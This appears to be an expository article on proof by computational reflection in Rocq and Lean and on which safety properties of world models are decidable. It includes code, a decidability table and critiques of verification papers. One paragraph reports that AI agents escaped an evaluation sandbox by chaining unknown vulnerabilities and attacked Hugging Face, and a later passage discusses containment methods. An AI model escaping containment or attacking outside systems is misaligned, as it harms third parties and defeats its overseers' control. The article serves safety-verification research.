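# Proof by computational reflection and decidable safety predicates

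## How a computation can count as a proof

Proof by computational reflection is a way to prove statements in a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. The user writes a second program, a checker, that returns true or false, and proves once that a result of "true" implies the property of interest. After that, running the checker on a particular case and getting "true" proves the property for that case. Rocq (called Coq until 2025) and Lean, two widely used proof assistants, both support the technique, and people have used it for algebra, logic and software verification. It can also be used to prove safety, where a checker takes a formal model of how a system and its surroundings can change and establishes that the model never enters a state its author has marked as bad.

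### Propositions, Booleans and the kernel

Rocq and Lean are based on type theory, in which every expression has a type. The number 7 has the type of natural numbers, `nat`, and a function that doubles a number has the type `nat -> nat`. Statements are types too. A *proposition* is a statement that may have a proof, and its members are its proofs, so proving a proposition means writing an expression of that type. All propositions belong to a type named `Prop`. The false statement "7 is even" is also a proposition, but it has no members. According to *Propositions*, a chapter of Lean's manual, only nonsensical statements are not propositions. An implication from P to Q is the type of functions that turn any proof of P into a proof of Q, so using a theorem means applying a function.

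A *Boolean* is one of the two values true and false, of type `bool`. A program can compute a Boolean and branch on it. But as the textbook chapter *Library Cpdt.Reflection* points out, no function in Rocq's language can do case analysis on a proposition, or `Prop`. For example, a program cannot inspect the proposition "No run of this model ever reaches a bad state" and return whether it is true. However, for any Boolean expression `b`, the equation `b = true` is a proposition, so a theorem can be about what a program returns.

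Proof assistants separate finding a proof from checking it. Commands called tactics assemble a proof, often by trial and error, and then a much smaller program, the *kernel*, checks that the finished expression has the required type. *QED at Large*, a survey of proof engineering (Ringer, Sergey and colleagues, 2020), uses this separation, the "de Bruijn criterion", to define what counts as a proof assistant. A bug in a tactic can waste the user's time but cannot make a false theorem pass, as the Lean manual also notes. The kernel remains part of the *trusted base*, meaning everything that must be correct for an accepted theorem to be true as stated. According to *Type Checking in Lean 4*, Lean's kernel is small enough that outside developers can write their own and recheck the same proofs.

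### Reduction

Besides checking types, the kernel evaluates expressions, a process called *reduction*. Its basic steps are substituting an argument into a function, replacing a defined name with its definition, and choosing the right branch of a case analysis once the form of the value is known. The Rocq Prover manual gives the example 1 + 1 = 2. Addition is defined by recursion on its first argument, so 1 + 1 reduces to the successor of 0 + 1, then to the successor of 1, which is 2, and the statement becomes 2 = 2.

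This is useful for proof because of the conversion rule, which Lean's *The Type System* states and Rocq shares. If two types reduce to the same result, anything of one type is also of the other. Reflexivity (`eq_refl` in Rocq, `rfl` in Lean) is the standard proof that a thing equals itself, so it proves 2 = 2. By the conversion rule, it also proves 1 + 1 = 2. The proof contains no lemma about addition and no record of the computation steps.

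The left-hand side can also be a call to a checker, as in `check input = true`. To accept reflexivity as a proof of this statement, the kernel has to reduce `check input`, which amounts to running the checker. If the result is `true`, the statement becomes `true = true` and the proof is complete. If the result is `false`, the kernel rejects the proof. The proof is a single use of reflexivity even if the run takes a million steps.

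### A large even number, proved twice

Evenness makes a convenient test because nothing about it is hard except the size of the number. Two rules define it in Rocq, where `O` is zero and `S` adds one:

```
Inductive even : nat -> Prop :=
  | even_zero : even O
  | even_step : forall k, even k -> even (S (S k)).
```

A direct proof that 2000 is even starts from `even_zero` and applies `even_step` a thousand times. Each application takes a number as an argument, and Rocq's basic natural numbers are unary, so 1998 is written as 1,998 successor symbols around a zero. Written out in full, these arguments alone contain 999,000 successor symbols, and the total grows with the square of the number being proved even.

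Measured times show this growth. In *Reification by Parametricity*, Gross, Erbsen and Chlipala used this method to prove that 2000 is even, which took 1.8 seconds. The blog post *computational reflection primer* reports 2.92 seconds to build the proof for 2048 and another 2.71 seconds to check it. For 4096, building the proof took 11.98 seconds and checking it took 16.01 seconds.

The reflective proof starts from a checker and a theorem about it:

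```
Fixpoint evenb (k : nat) : bool :=
  match k with
  | O => true
  | S O => false
  | S (S j) => evenb j
  end.
```

Theorem evenb_sound : forall k, evenb k = true -> even k.
Proof.
  fix IH 1. intros [|[|j]] h.
  - exact even_zero.
  - discriminate h.
  - exact (even_step j (IH j h)).
Qed.

Theorem even_2000 : even 2000.
Proof. exact (evenb_sound 2000 eq_refl). Qed.
```

The proof of `evenb_sound` has the same three cases as the program. Zero is even by the first rule. For the number 1, the hypothesis reduces to `false = true`, which is impossible. For j + 2, the hypothesis `evenb (S (S j)) = true` reduces to `evenb j = true`, so applying the theorem to the smaller number j gives a proof of `even j`, and applying `even_step` once then proves `even (S (S j))`. The last theorem applies `evenb_sound` to 2000 and a reflexivity proof, which the kernel checks by running `evenb`. Gross and colleagues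 measured 0.004 seconds for their version of this step. The blog post's figures for 2048 are 0.03 seconds to build and 0.07 to check.

Part of that gap comes from repetition in the direct proof. Gross and colleagues acknowledge that a system that stored repeated parts only once could shrink this proof to linear size, but Coq did not do so at the time, and they thought it risky to depend on such sharing. The reflective proof is small without sharing, and it is in effect a compressed form of the direct proof. If the soundness theorem is a function that reduction may unfold, evaluating the short proof of `even 2048` produces the long chain of rule applications, and in the blog post, Coq confirms by reflexivity that the two proofs are equal.

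This works only if the computation reduces all the way to `true`, and a variable or an axiom can prevent that. For an unknown n, `evenb (S (S n))` reduces only to `evenb n`, so the method can prove particular cases, but general laws need ordinary proof. An axiom can block reduction because it has no definition to unfold. The Lean manual gives the example of a number whose definition uses an axiom about equivalent propositions. Compiled code prints it as 2, but it does not reduce to a numeral. A checker meant to run in the kernel must therefore avoid axioms in the parts the kernel has to reduce.

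A rejected proof does not establish whether the property holds. `evenb 255` reduces to `false`, so the kernel rejects the reflexivity step, but `evenb_sound` applies only when `evenb` returns `true`. *Soundness* is the theorem that the property holds whenever the checker returns `true`. *Completeness*, the theorem that the checker returns `true` whenever the property holds, needs a separate proof.

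### The parts of the method

The input in the example so far was a number, but most problems need a richer description, as a small change to the example shows. Gross and colleagues asked for a proof that 10 × 10 × … × 10, with nine factors, is even. A person can tell at once, since a product is even if any factor is. The checker on unary numbers took a bit over three minutes, because its input was only the resulting number, a billion successors long, with no record of the multiplication. The solution is to give the checker the expression itself as data.

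Set out in order, the method then has four parts:

1. A data type D whose members describe problems. For the products, these are trees built from zero, successor and multiplication.
2. A denotation function, which assigns to each description d the proposition P(d) that it stands for. Here a recursive function computes the number that the tree represents, and P(d) says that this number is even.
3. A checker from D to `bool`. On trees it answers true for zero, reverses its answer at each successor, and answers true for a product if it does so for either factor.
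4. A soundness theorem: for every d, if `check d = true` then P(d).

If the checker returns true on a particular d, then `sound d eq_refl` is a proof of P(d). The check is instant with the product in this form.

Under the third rule, the checker returns true for a successor because it returns false for the number before it, so the soundness proof depends on the fact that "false" means odd. Soundness alone is too weak as an induction hypothesis. The induction has to prove both directions together, that the checker returns true exactly when the number is even. Soundness is one direction of that result.

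The statement the user wants to prove must still be translated into data that describe it. A tactic normally performs this translation, usually called reification, outside the logic, because no function inside the logic can inspect a proposition. The translation need not be trusted. As Malecha, Chlipala and colleagues (2013) describe in *MirrorShard*, the kernel reduces the denotation of the data and compares it with the original goal, so it rejects the proof if the translation is faulty. Their introductory example also shows that a verified procedure may return more than a yes or no. Given the equation f(a, g(b)) = f(c, g(h(a))), the procedure strips off the matching function symbols and returns what is left to prove, a = c and b = h(a). Its soundness theorem establishes that these two equations imply the original one.

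Authors often write system models as data from the start, so these models need little reification. The denotation then needs the most careful reading, because if P(d) is weaker than "this system is safe", even a flawless checker will prove only the weaker statement.

Rocq and Lean both offer standard ways to link propositions to Booleans, so users need not build the link each time. *An introduction to small scale reflection in Coq* (Gonthier and Mahboubi, 2010) presents SSReflect, an extension of Rocq that provides the `reflect` relation for this purpose. Lean provides the type class `Decidable`.

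### Where the idea came from

The method is older than either system. Boyer and Moore (1979), in *Metafunctions*, wanted to let users of their automatic theorem prover add new proof procedures without endangering its soundness. Editing the prover's code risked introducing bugs, and guiding the prover by hand was tedious. They let the user define a function on data that represent formulas, and had the prover prove the function correct before using it. A function named MEANING, which serves as the denotation, gives the value of a represented term under an assignment of values to its variables. The correctness theorem is that the user's function never changes that value. Once the theorem was proved, the prover ran the function as compiled code inside its simplifier.

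Boyer and Moore's main example, CANCEL, removes common terms from the two sides of an equation, so that b + (c + (i + x)) = (a + (i + j)) + (k + x) becomes b + c = a + (j + k). Its definition took about 100 lines. They said the main obstacle to the approach was proving such functions correct by machine. Boyer, Kaufmann and Moore later described a reworked version for ACL2, the successor system, in *Metafunctions in Nqthm and Acl2*.

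In 1997 Samuel Boutin used reflection in Coq to build efficient decision procedures, including one for equations in rings, and prove them correct. Type theory suited the idea well because its kernel already performed reduction, so it needed no separate mechanism to install the new code.

*Metatheory and Reflection in Theorem Proving* (Harrison, 1995) questioned whether the effort was worthwhile. It defended the design of the HOL system, in which every theorem must come from a handful of primitive rules (eight, in HOL's case). Users can program any proof procedure without verifying it, since a faulty one fails to produce a theorem, but every computation has to pass through those rules step by step. Critics called this hopelessly slow, but Harrison found that they had offered almost no evidence. In Harrison's experience, the scarce resource was the user's thinking time. This is true of much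 interactive mathematics, but it fits less well when a proof consists mostly of visiting a very large number of cases, as it usually does when a checker goes through the states of a model.

Harrison's survey also distinguishes computational reflection from the reflection principles studied in logic, in the tradition of Gödel and Feferman. A reflection principle is a statement added to a theory T to assert that T is sound, meaning that if T proves φ, then φ holds. Applied to a contradiction, the principle implies that T is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a sufficiently strong consistent theory cannot prove its own consistency, so adding the principle gives a stronger theory. Computational reflection adds no strength, because `evenb_sound` is an ordinary theorem about one short program, and anything it helps to prove already had a proof, though perhaps one too long to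 write down.

### World models and safety properties

When the method is applied to safety, the data is a *world model*, a formal description of the states a system and its surroundings can be in and of how they change. The simplest kind consists of a set of states, a subset of initial states, and a relation between each state and the states that can follow it in one step. A run starts in an initial state and takes any number of steps. A *safety property* is the claim that no run reaches a bad state or, for models with probabilities, that the probability of reaching one is at most a stated value. A claim that something good will eventually happen is a different kind of property.

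Runs can be of any length, so trying them all is not an option. The standard way round this is an *inductive invariant*, a set J of states that meets three conditions:

- every initial state is in J;
- no bad state is in J;
- every step from a state in J leads to a state in J.

Every state on every run lies in J, by induction on the number of steps, so none is bad. The conditions concern only single states and single steps, so a checker can test them by enumeration when the model is finite.

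This kind of question arises in guaranteed safe AI, a term that Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) use in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* for a family of approaches with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the outside world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier supplies an auditable certificate that the system meets the specification relative to the model. They use "safety" more broadly than the definition above, to cover the most important requirements of any kind. They also accept less than a full proof from the verifier, such as an upper bound on the probability of a violation. A proof by reflection could serve as the certificate, with the checker and its soundness theorem in place of the verifier.

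A proof relative to a world model applies to the real system only as far as the model is accurate. Dalrymple and colleagues sort world models by how much safety each kind would give, from a black-box simulator trained on data, near the bottom, through causal models that human experts have fully audited, to formally verified abstractions of physical law. They answer the objection that the world is too complex to model well enough by saying that a model can include its own uncertainty, and that every other approach to safety also depends on assumptions about the world but leaves them unstated. This reply is sound as far as it goes, but a stated assumption can still weaken the guarantee. In one of their examples, a model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a proof covers n steps. The real system then meets the specification with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For an error rate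 of one in a thousand and a thousand steps, this lower bound is about 37 percent, however rigorous the proof.

### A tank with a pump

A model small enough to hold in the head will serve as the running example. A tank has a water level ℓ, a whole number from 0 to 12, and a pump that is on or off, which makes 26 states. At each step consumers draw a demand d of 0, 1 or 2 units, and a running pump adds 3. Writing p = 1 for a pump that is on and p = 0 for one that is off, the next state is

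ℓ′ = ℓ + 3p − d, clipped to the range 0 to 12

p′ = 1 if ℓ ≤ 5, and p′ = 0 otherwise.

The tank starts at level 6 with the pump off. Levels 0 and 12 are bad whether the pump is on or off, because the tank is empty at 0 and full at 12.

The controller sets the pump by the current level ℓ, before the step changes it, so it reacts late. If the first demand is 2, the level falls to 4 but the pump stays off, because the controller acted on a reading of 6. If the second demand is also 2, the level falls to 2 before the pump is on. The model assigns no probabilities to the demands. Its safety property is that the level stays between 1 and 11 for every sequence of demands, of any length.

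## Which safety properties of a world model can be decided

The claim that the tank is safe is a single statement about one model, and a single statement cannot be undecidable. It is either true or false, so either a program that always prints "true" or one that always prints "false" gives the right answer, even if nobody knows which. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs a forbidden action if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. That program is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true. The conjecture has no known counterexample below 4 × 10¹⁸ and, as of November 2026, no proof.

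A *decidable predicate* is a property for which one terminating program gives the right answer on every input. Whether a safety property of world models is decidable depends on which models the program has to handle. If the tank is the only model, the program can return a fixed answer. If it has to handle all finite models, it has to search. If the models can be arbitrary computer programs, no such program exists.

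### Bounded and unbounded claims

A finite check can decide the claim "no run of the tank reaches a bad state within n steps". Each step has three possible demands, so there are 3ⁿ demand sequences, about 3.5 billion for n = 20. Instead of trying them all, a checker can keep the set of states reached so far and extend it one step at a time. The tank has 26 states, so each extension computes at most 26 × 3 = 78 successors, whatever the value of n.

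Without the bound, the claim covers infinitely many step counts. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1*, write Viol(P, x, s) for the relation that program P, run on input x for s steps, has produced a violation. Running P for s steps settles any single case. The two claims of interest are then:

P is unsafe: ∃x ∃s Viol(P, x, s)

P is safe: ∀x ∀s ¬Viol(P, x, s)

Logicians call a statement of the first form Σ1 and one of the second form Π1. A Σ1 statement asserts that something passes a decidable test, so if it is true it has a finite witness, here an input and a step count that anyone can check. A Π1 statement asserts that every case passes such a test. Passing a million tests doesn't settle the remaining cases, which require a proof.

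Turing's theorem on the halting problem implies that no program can decide the Π1 claim in general. Suppose a program could decide safety for all programs. Given any machine M, one could write a program that simulates M and then, if the simulation ends, does something forbidden. This program is safe exactly when M never halts, so the decider would also decide halting, which the theorem rules out. Kang and Kim state two assumptions behind the argument. At least one program must be able to violate the specification, since otherwise every program is safe and the question is trivially decidable. Simulating M must also neither cause a violation nor prevent the later one.

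Running an unsafe program long enough always exposes it, but Pérez-Acle shows that no method of checking finite evidence can approve every safe program without also approving some unsafe ones. For some other requirements, finite evidence cannot always confirm either a violation or compliance. One is that a program's published output must not depend on a secret. An observer cannot always rule out a leak, because two outputs that agree so far may still diverge, or confirm one, because an output that has stopped looks the same as one that is slow. Another such requirement is that every request eventually gets an answer.

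A reflective checker that always terminates, has a soundness theorem, and accepts arbitrary programs as input must return false on some safe programs, so it is incomplete. Pérez-Acle's proof, adapted here to a checker that always terminates, constructs such a program. The program q runs the checker on q's own code and performs the forbidden action if the result is true. If the result were true, q would be unsafe, which contradicts soundness. So the result is false, q does nothing, and q is safe. The program is only a constant number of bits longer than the checker.

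The argument just given proves that q is safe, and it relies only on the checker's soundness theorem. So q's safety can be proved, even though this checker cannot certify it. If q instead searches through all proofs in the theory for one of its own safety, the argument relies on the theory being consistent. By Gödel's second theorem, the theory cannot prove its own consistency.

Cutting off every run after T steps makes safety decidable, but deciding it can still be slow. Pérez-Acle proves that any checker that is always right about such runs must take essentially all T steps on some program, because a program can run the checker on its own code and then do the opposite of what the checker predicts. In the worst case, an infallible check of the code is therefore no faster than running it in a sandbox. Such programs have to be built adversarially, and in Pérez-Acle's simulations on 2.2 million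 random programs, typical programs did not slow the checker in this way.

For a finite model, checking runs up to a fixed length can determine whether a run of any length reaches a bad state. A shortest run to a bad state never visits the same state twice, so in the tank it has at most 25 steps. "No bad state within 25 steps" is therefore equivalent to "no bad state ever". The same reasoning applies to a machine with m bits of memory, but such a machine has 2ᵐ states. At 300 bits that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far too many to visit one by one.

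### Results by class of model

For a finite model written out as a graph, a search from the initial states decides whether a bad state is reachable, in time proportional to the number of states and steps. Temporal logics extend this to statements about the order of events, such as "whenever the level falls below 3, the pump comes on before the tank is empty". Clarke, Emerson and Sistla (1986) gave an algorithm for the logic CTL whose running time is proportional to the size of the model times the length of the formula. For another common logic, LTL, Sistla and Clarke (1985) proved the problem PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems solvable in polynomial memory. All known algorithms for it take exponential time in the worst case, but the exponential growth comes from the length of the formula, which is usually short.

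Timed automata add clocks to finite automata. The clocks run at the same rate, and the model can reset them and compare them with constants. Timed automata have infinitely many states because clock values are real numbers. Alur and Dill showed that these states fall into finitely many regions, and that no test in the model distinguishes two clock readings in the same region. *From Timed Automata to Logic* (Laroussinie, 1995) describes how this technique extends the algorithms for finite automata to timed ones. Reachability is PSPACE-complete. This result depends on the constants being rational. Reachability becomes undecidable with coefficients from {1, √2}, according to *An undecidable problem for timed automata* (1999).

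Hybrid automata combine discrete modes with quantities that change continuously. In *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?*, Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues (1998) studied rectangular automata, in which each quantity has a range of possible rates in each mode. One of their examples is a water level that falls at 2 to 4 cm per second or rises at 1 to 3, depending on a valve. They proved that reachability is decidable in polynomial space if the model never compares two variables with different rate ranges and resets a variable whenever its rate range changes. Dropping either condition makes the problem undecidable. Adding a single stopwatch, a clock that the model can pause, to a timed automaton is enough to make reachability undecidable. The reset condition is severe for physical models, because the water level in a tank does not jump when a valve turns.

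Safety is likewise decidable for some probabilistic models and undecidable for others. In a finite Markov decision process, each state offers a choice of actions, and the chosen action determines the probabilities of the next state. Bianco and de Alfaro (1995) showed how to check probability bounds for these models in time polynomial in the size of the model. One such bound is that the probability of reaching a bad state does not exceed a given value, whichever actions are chosen.

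*On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning and Infinite-Horizon Partially Observable Markov Decision Problems* (Madani, Hanks and Condon, 1999) proves that when the chooser receives only partial information about the state and the number of steps is unlimited, no algorithm can decide whether some plan succeeds with probability above a given threshold. The result extends to models in which the aim is to avoid certain states, and to approximate versions of the problem. The chooser's knowledge is now one of infinitely many probability distributions over states. If it matters only which outcomes are possible, not how likely they are, the chooser can track just the set of possible states, and a finite model has finitely many such sets. *Quantum partially observable Markov decision processes* (2014) accordingly lists the question of whether some policy can reach a goal state as decidable.

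This undecidability applies to the search for a policy. Once a designer fixes a controller with finite memory, and if the environment is finite and has no further choices to make, the two form a finite Markov chain, and the probability of reaching a bad state is computable. The problem becomes undecidable again if the model includes an adversary who also sees only part of the state.

For models with real-valued quantities, the basic positive result is Tarski's method for deciding whether a sentence about real numbers is true. It covers every sentence made from polynomial equations and inequalities, logical connectives, and the quantifiers "for all" and "there exists". RAND published the method as *A Decision Method for Elementary Algebra and Geometry*. The method works by eliminating the quantifiers, which takes doubly exponential time in the worst case, according to MathWorld, which cites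 Davenport and Heintz (1988).

Adding the sine function makes the theory of the real numbers undecidable. A real number n is an integer exactly when sin(πn) = 0, so the extended language can express whether a polynomial equation has an integer solution, and no algorithm can decide this for all equations. In 1968, Richardson proved a related undecidability result for expressions with sine. The equation of motion of a simple pendulum contains a sine, so this affects quite ordinary models. It is not known whether the theory stays decidable when the exponential function is added instead. Tarski conjectured that it does, and *Tameness and Complexity in Quantum Field Theory and Gravity* (2026) still lists this as a conjecture.

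Safety can be hard to decide even for a model with no choices and no probabilities. In a linear recurrence sequence, such as the Fibonacci numbers, each term is a fixed weighted sum of the preceding few. The Skolem Problem is to decide whether such a sequence of integers ever contains a zero. *Rich Sequences and Decidability of Arithmetic Theories* (2026) gives an equivalent form, which is to decide whether a simple loop with linear updates ever stops. Procedures exist when each term depends on at most four predecessors, but according to *Twisted Rational Zeros and Local-Global Principles for Linear Recurrence Sequences* (2026) the problem is open for five or more. Luca, Ouaknine and Worrell have a general result, which *On quantitative aspects of ideal membership certificate and GCD inequality for polynomials* (2026) describes as conditional on Cramér's conjecture about gaps between primes.

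Deciding the corresponding safety property, that no term is ever negative, is at least as hard as the Skolem Problem. If uₙ is an integer sequence of this kind, then so is uₙ² − 1, and its terms are all non-negative exactly when no uₙ is zero.

Rice's theorem is the standard negative result for programs in general. It states that no algorithm can decide whether the function a program computes has a given property, unless every computable function has that property or none does (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026, *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*). The theorem does not cover properties of the program's text, such as having at most 100 states. It also does not directly cover escape from a sandbox, which is a property of the program's run, not of the function it computes, so Kang and Kim argue from Turing's theorem instead.

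| Model class | Question | Decidable? | Cost | Original theorem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finite model, written out as a graph | Is a bad state reachable? | Yes | Linear in states and steps | Graph search |
| Finite model | Does a CTL formula hold? | Yes | Model size times formula length | Clarke, Emerson and Sistla |
| Finite model | Does an LTL formula hold? | Yes | PSPACE-complete | Sistla and Clarke |
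| Timed automata, rational constants | Is a bad state reachable? | Yes | PSPACE-complete | Alur and Dill |
| Finite Markov decision processes | Is the worst-case probability of a bad state at most p? | Yes | Polynomial | Bianco and de Alfaro |
| The same under partial observation, no step limit | Does some plan succeed with probability above p? | No | None | Madani and colleagues |
| Polynomial inequalities over the reals | Is a sentence true? | Yes | Doubly exponential | Tarski |
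| The same with sine | Is a sentence true? | No | None | Richardson |
| Rectangular hybrid automata under both conditions | Is a bad state reachable? | Yes | Polynomial space | Henzinger and colleagues |
| Timed automata with one stopwatch | Is a bad state reachable? | No | None | Henzinger and colleagues |
| General programs | Does the computed function have a given non-trivial property? | No | None | Rice |
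| General programs | Does a run ever violate the specification? | No | None | Turing |

### Four ways to make a property checkable

A designer whose model falls in an undecidable class has four options, each with a drawback: bound the horizon, over-approximate the model by a finite one, restrict the modelling language, or require a certificate.

Bounding the horizon replaces "never" with "not within n steps", so the result does not cover step n + 1. That may be enough for a system with a fixed mission time, such as a rocket launch. Even with a bounded horizon, each step has infinitely many cases if the inputs or states are real numbers, and the checker needs a method such as Tarski's to cover them together.

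Over-approximation replaces the model with a simpler one that allows everything the original allows, and possibly more. A map sends each original state to an abstract state, and it must send initial states to initial states, bad states to bad states, and every original step to an abstract step. Any original run to a bad state then maps to an abstract run to a bad state, so if the abstract model has no such run, the original is safe. Dalrymple and colleagues want world models to over-approximate the effects of an AI system wherever feasible.

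A violation found in an over-approximation may not exist in the original model. If the tank's model drops the pump variable and keeps only the level, the pump may be either on or off at every step. This leaves 13 states and allows the abstract run 6 → 9 → 12, which ends with a full tank. That run requires the pump to be on at the start, but in the original it is off. The full model is safe, so this is a false alarm, and putting the pump variable back removes it. Over-approximation is therefore incomplete. It also does not preserve claims that something is possible, such as "the controller can bring the level to 8", because the abstract run may have no counterpart in the original.

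A designer can restrict the modelling language to a decidable class, for example by using rational constants or by obeying Henzinger and colleagues' two conditions. The checker can then be both sound and complete, but the models can describe less. If the designer forces a system into a language that does not fit it, the checker gives exact answers about a model that does not match the system. Combining restriction with over-approximation avoids this if the restricted model provably allows every behaviour of the original. Henzinger and colleagues recommend rectangular automata partly because these automata can conservatively approximate more complicated motion.

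When a certificate is used to prove safety, the difficulty lies in finding the certificate rather than checking it. An inductive invariant is one kind of certificate, and its three conditions can be decidable even when reachability is not. For example, no algorithm can decide in general whether a machine halts if it has two counters and its steps add 1, subtract 1 or test for zero. Henzinger and colleagues derived their negative results from this fact. But if the counters are treated as real numbers and the proposed invariant consists of polynomial inequalities, Tarski's method can decide each of the three conditions. The designer still has no assurance of an answer, because the search for an invariant may never succeed, even for a safe model.

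Gumbau Mezquita finds similar trade-offs in AI containment. Shielding, proof-carrying code, planning over a bounded horizon and boxing each sacrifice generality, timely verification or the exactness of the guarantee. Gumbau Mezquita also warns that restricting a question to finite structures does not always make it decidable. Checking a property of one fixed finite structure is decidable, but by Trakhtenbrot's theorem no algorithm can decide whether a property holds in all finite structures. In the tank example, a checker can decide by search whether the property holds for a capacity of 12 or 13. A claim about tanks of every capacity needs another kind of proof, such as one using an invariant with the capacity as a variable.

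### Whether better search changes the limits

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from an evaluation sandbox and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The sandbox had passed its tests, but the agents chained together previously unknown vulnerabilities. After this incident, Kang and Kim asked whether AI systems, which are now good at finding both exploits and proofs, could also get around undecidability.

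Kang and Kim study a loop in which a statistical proposer generates candidates and a deductive verifier tests each one. Let R(a, w) be a decidable relation meaning that w solves problem a, and let Y be the set of problems that have a solution. On problem a, the loop tries up to b(a) candidates, returning "yes" at the first success and "no" if none succeeds. Every "yes" is correct. They prove that if Y is undecidable, the loop wrongly returns "no" on infinitely many problems in Y, for any computable proposer and budget b.

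There must be infinitely many wrong answers, because a finite number could be listed in a table and corrected, giving a program that decides Y, which is impossible. Removing the budget does not help, because the loop then runs forever on problems without a solution. Random sampling does not help either, because, as Pérez-Acle notes, a randomised classifier that is right with probability at least 2/3 on every program can be converted into a deterministic one.

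The theorem is correct, but it applies equally to a proposer trained on every known exploit and to one that counts 0, 1, 2 and so on, so it cannot measure how much a better proposer helps. The infinitely many errors may also be rare among the problems that arise in practice. The theorem does imply that failing to find an exploit is not a general certificate of safety, however capable the attacker.

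Kang and Kim note that undecidability means no single procedure can sort all programs into safe and unsafe, so a particular model may still have a safety proof. If a bound on the search is known, the loop's "no" becomes reliable. In the tank example, trying all 3²⁵ (about 850 billion) demand sequences of length 25 decides whether the model is safe. A proposer can also search for proofs. "This model has a safety proof" is a Σ1 statement with the proof as its witness, and a single valid proof establishes the Π1 claim that all runs are safe. A better proposer may find an invariant that a worse one would miss.

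### The argument from Kolmogorov complexity

In *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, Hasan (2026) argues for a limit that comes from information rather than from unbounded runs. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program that outputs x. Hasan encodes an AI system's input, its output and a policy as one string x, and writes P(x) for the statement that the output complies with the policy.

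For any sound theory whose proofs a program can list, and for all sufficiently large n, the theory proves no statement of the form "P(x) and K(x) > n". If it did, a program could search the proofs until it found a proof of such a statement, then print the x in it. That program needs only a fixed part plus about log n bits to store n, so for large n it is shorter than n bits. But it outputs x, so K(x) is less than n, and the theory has proved something false.

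Hasan concludes from this that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant instances above any given complexity. This does not follow, because a verifier only has to prove P(x), not that x is complex. The obstacle in the proof is the claim K(x) > n, which Chaitin showed in 1974 to be unprovable for large n, and it remains even if P is trivial.

Evenness is a counterexample to Hasan's argument. Half of all binary strings of a given length represent even numbers, so even numbers can have arbitrarily high complexity, as the argument requires, yet a checker can certify every one of them by looking at the last digit. Similarly, a policy for cars might require the planned stopping point to be at least two metres short of the obstacle. Checking this takes one comparison, even if the sensor readings contain a million random digits.

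If P is undecidable, a sound verifier can miss compliant instances because of the form of the property. The instances need not be highly complex, as the very short Goldbach program shows. Hasan proposes attaching a proof to each instance. If the conclusion were right, this would not help, because a theory that cannot prove P(x) has no proof to attach. The theorem creates no obstacle for a given model with a decidable safety property.

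Gumbau Mezquita makes a related mistake about systems that modify themselves. The theorem is that, for certain rules of self-modification, no algorithm decides for every program whether a safety property survives the next change. Gumbau Mezquita concludes from this that lasting safety can be certified only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing. A counterexample is a rule that swaps the answers 0 and 1 and leaves the program without an answer in all other cases. Under this rule, a program that always answers 0 alternates forever between always answering 0 and always answering 1, but a one-line induction proves that it always gives an answer.

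### Properties that the model does not define

Some requirements cannot be checked because the model's state does not determine whether they hold. The tank model's state consists of a water level and a pump setting. It includes no people, and two situations with the same level and pump setting may differ in whether someone downstream is hurt. No algorithm can therefore compute from the state whether "nobody is harmed" is true. The requirement is not yet a property of the tank model, so it cannot be classed as decidable or undecidable.

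In a proof assistant, a user can declare a predicate `harmed` on states without defining it, but a checker that depends on `harmed` then cannot reduce to `true`. The user could complete a proof by adding an axiom that harm occurs only at levels 0 and 12, but that axiom would be the only connection between water levels and harm to people.

Designers usually fix this by adding variables for the people affected and for how water reaches them, or by declaring certain water levels bad and arguing outside the logic that avoiding them prevents harm. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that harm and causation are hard to formalise in general, though theoretical proposals exist and a definition for a particular context is sometimes possible.

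Other properties are well defined but need more than the current state. "The pump never runs for more than four steps in a row" depends on the history, but adding a counter to the state makes it an ordinary safety property. Pérez-Acle's confidentiality requirement compares two runs with different secrets, so a checker for a finite model has to follow two copies of the model together. Whether a controller caused a shortage is even harder to decide, because under many accounts of causation the answer depends on what would have happened if the controller had acted differently. The designer has to specify which alternative action counts before the property can be checked.

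## Boolean predicates and the reflect relation in SSReflect

In Rocq, a decidable safety property can be written as a proposition, such as "no run from an initial state ends in a bad state", or as a program that returns true or false. SSReflect's convention is to write the property as a function into `bool` and then prove one lemma linking that function to the proposition. Mathematical Components, a large library of formal mathematics built on SSReflect, follows this convention throughout.

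Gonthier and Mahboubi contrast this "small-scale" reflection with the traditional kind. In traditional reflection, a tactic such as `ring` performs the reification, and the user never sees the resulting data. In small-scale reflection, Boolean expressions appear in lemma statements, and the user chooses at each step which form to work with. Even a program as small as the truth table for "and" is useful.

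The method comes from Gonthier's formal proof of the four colour theorem, completed in Coq in 2005. The theorem states that any map can be coloured with four colours so that neighbouring regions have different colours. Gonthier built on a 1997 proof by Robertson, Sanders, Seymour and Thomas that checks 633 configurations, each a cluster of regions inside a ring of up to 14 others. A ring of 14 regions has 199,291 colourings, counting those that differ only by a swap of colours as one. Gonthier had Coq handle these cases by computation. Tactics that work directly on logical statements scale poorly to so many cases, as Gladshtein, Pîrlea and Sergey (2024) note in *Small Scale Reflection for the Working Lean User*.

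### The relation between a Boolean and a proposition

SSReflect first needs a way to use a Boolean as a statement. It does this with a coercion, a function that Rocq inserts automatically when an expression has the wrong type:

```
Coercion is_true (b : bool) := b = true.
```

Where Rocq expects a proposition, it coerces a Boolean `b` to `b = true`. It does not print the coercion, so `b` looks like an ordinary proposition.

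The link to an independent proposition P is the `reflect` relation. Rocq Prover's *Library Corelib.Init.Datatypes* defines it with two constructors, whose arguments are named here for clarity:

```
Inductive reflect (P : Prop) : bool -> Set :=
  | ReflectT (holds : P)   : reflect P true
  | ReflectF (fails : ~ P) : reflect P false.
```

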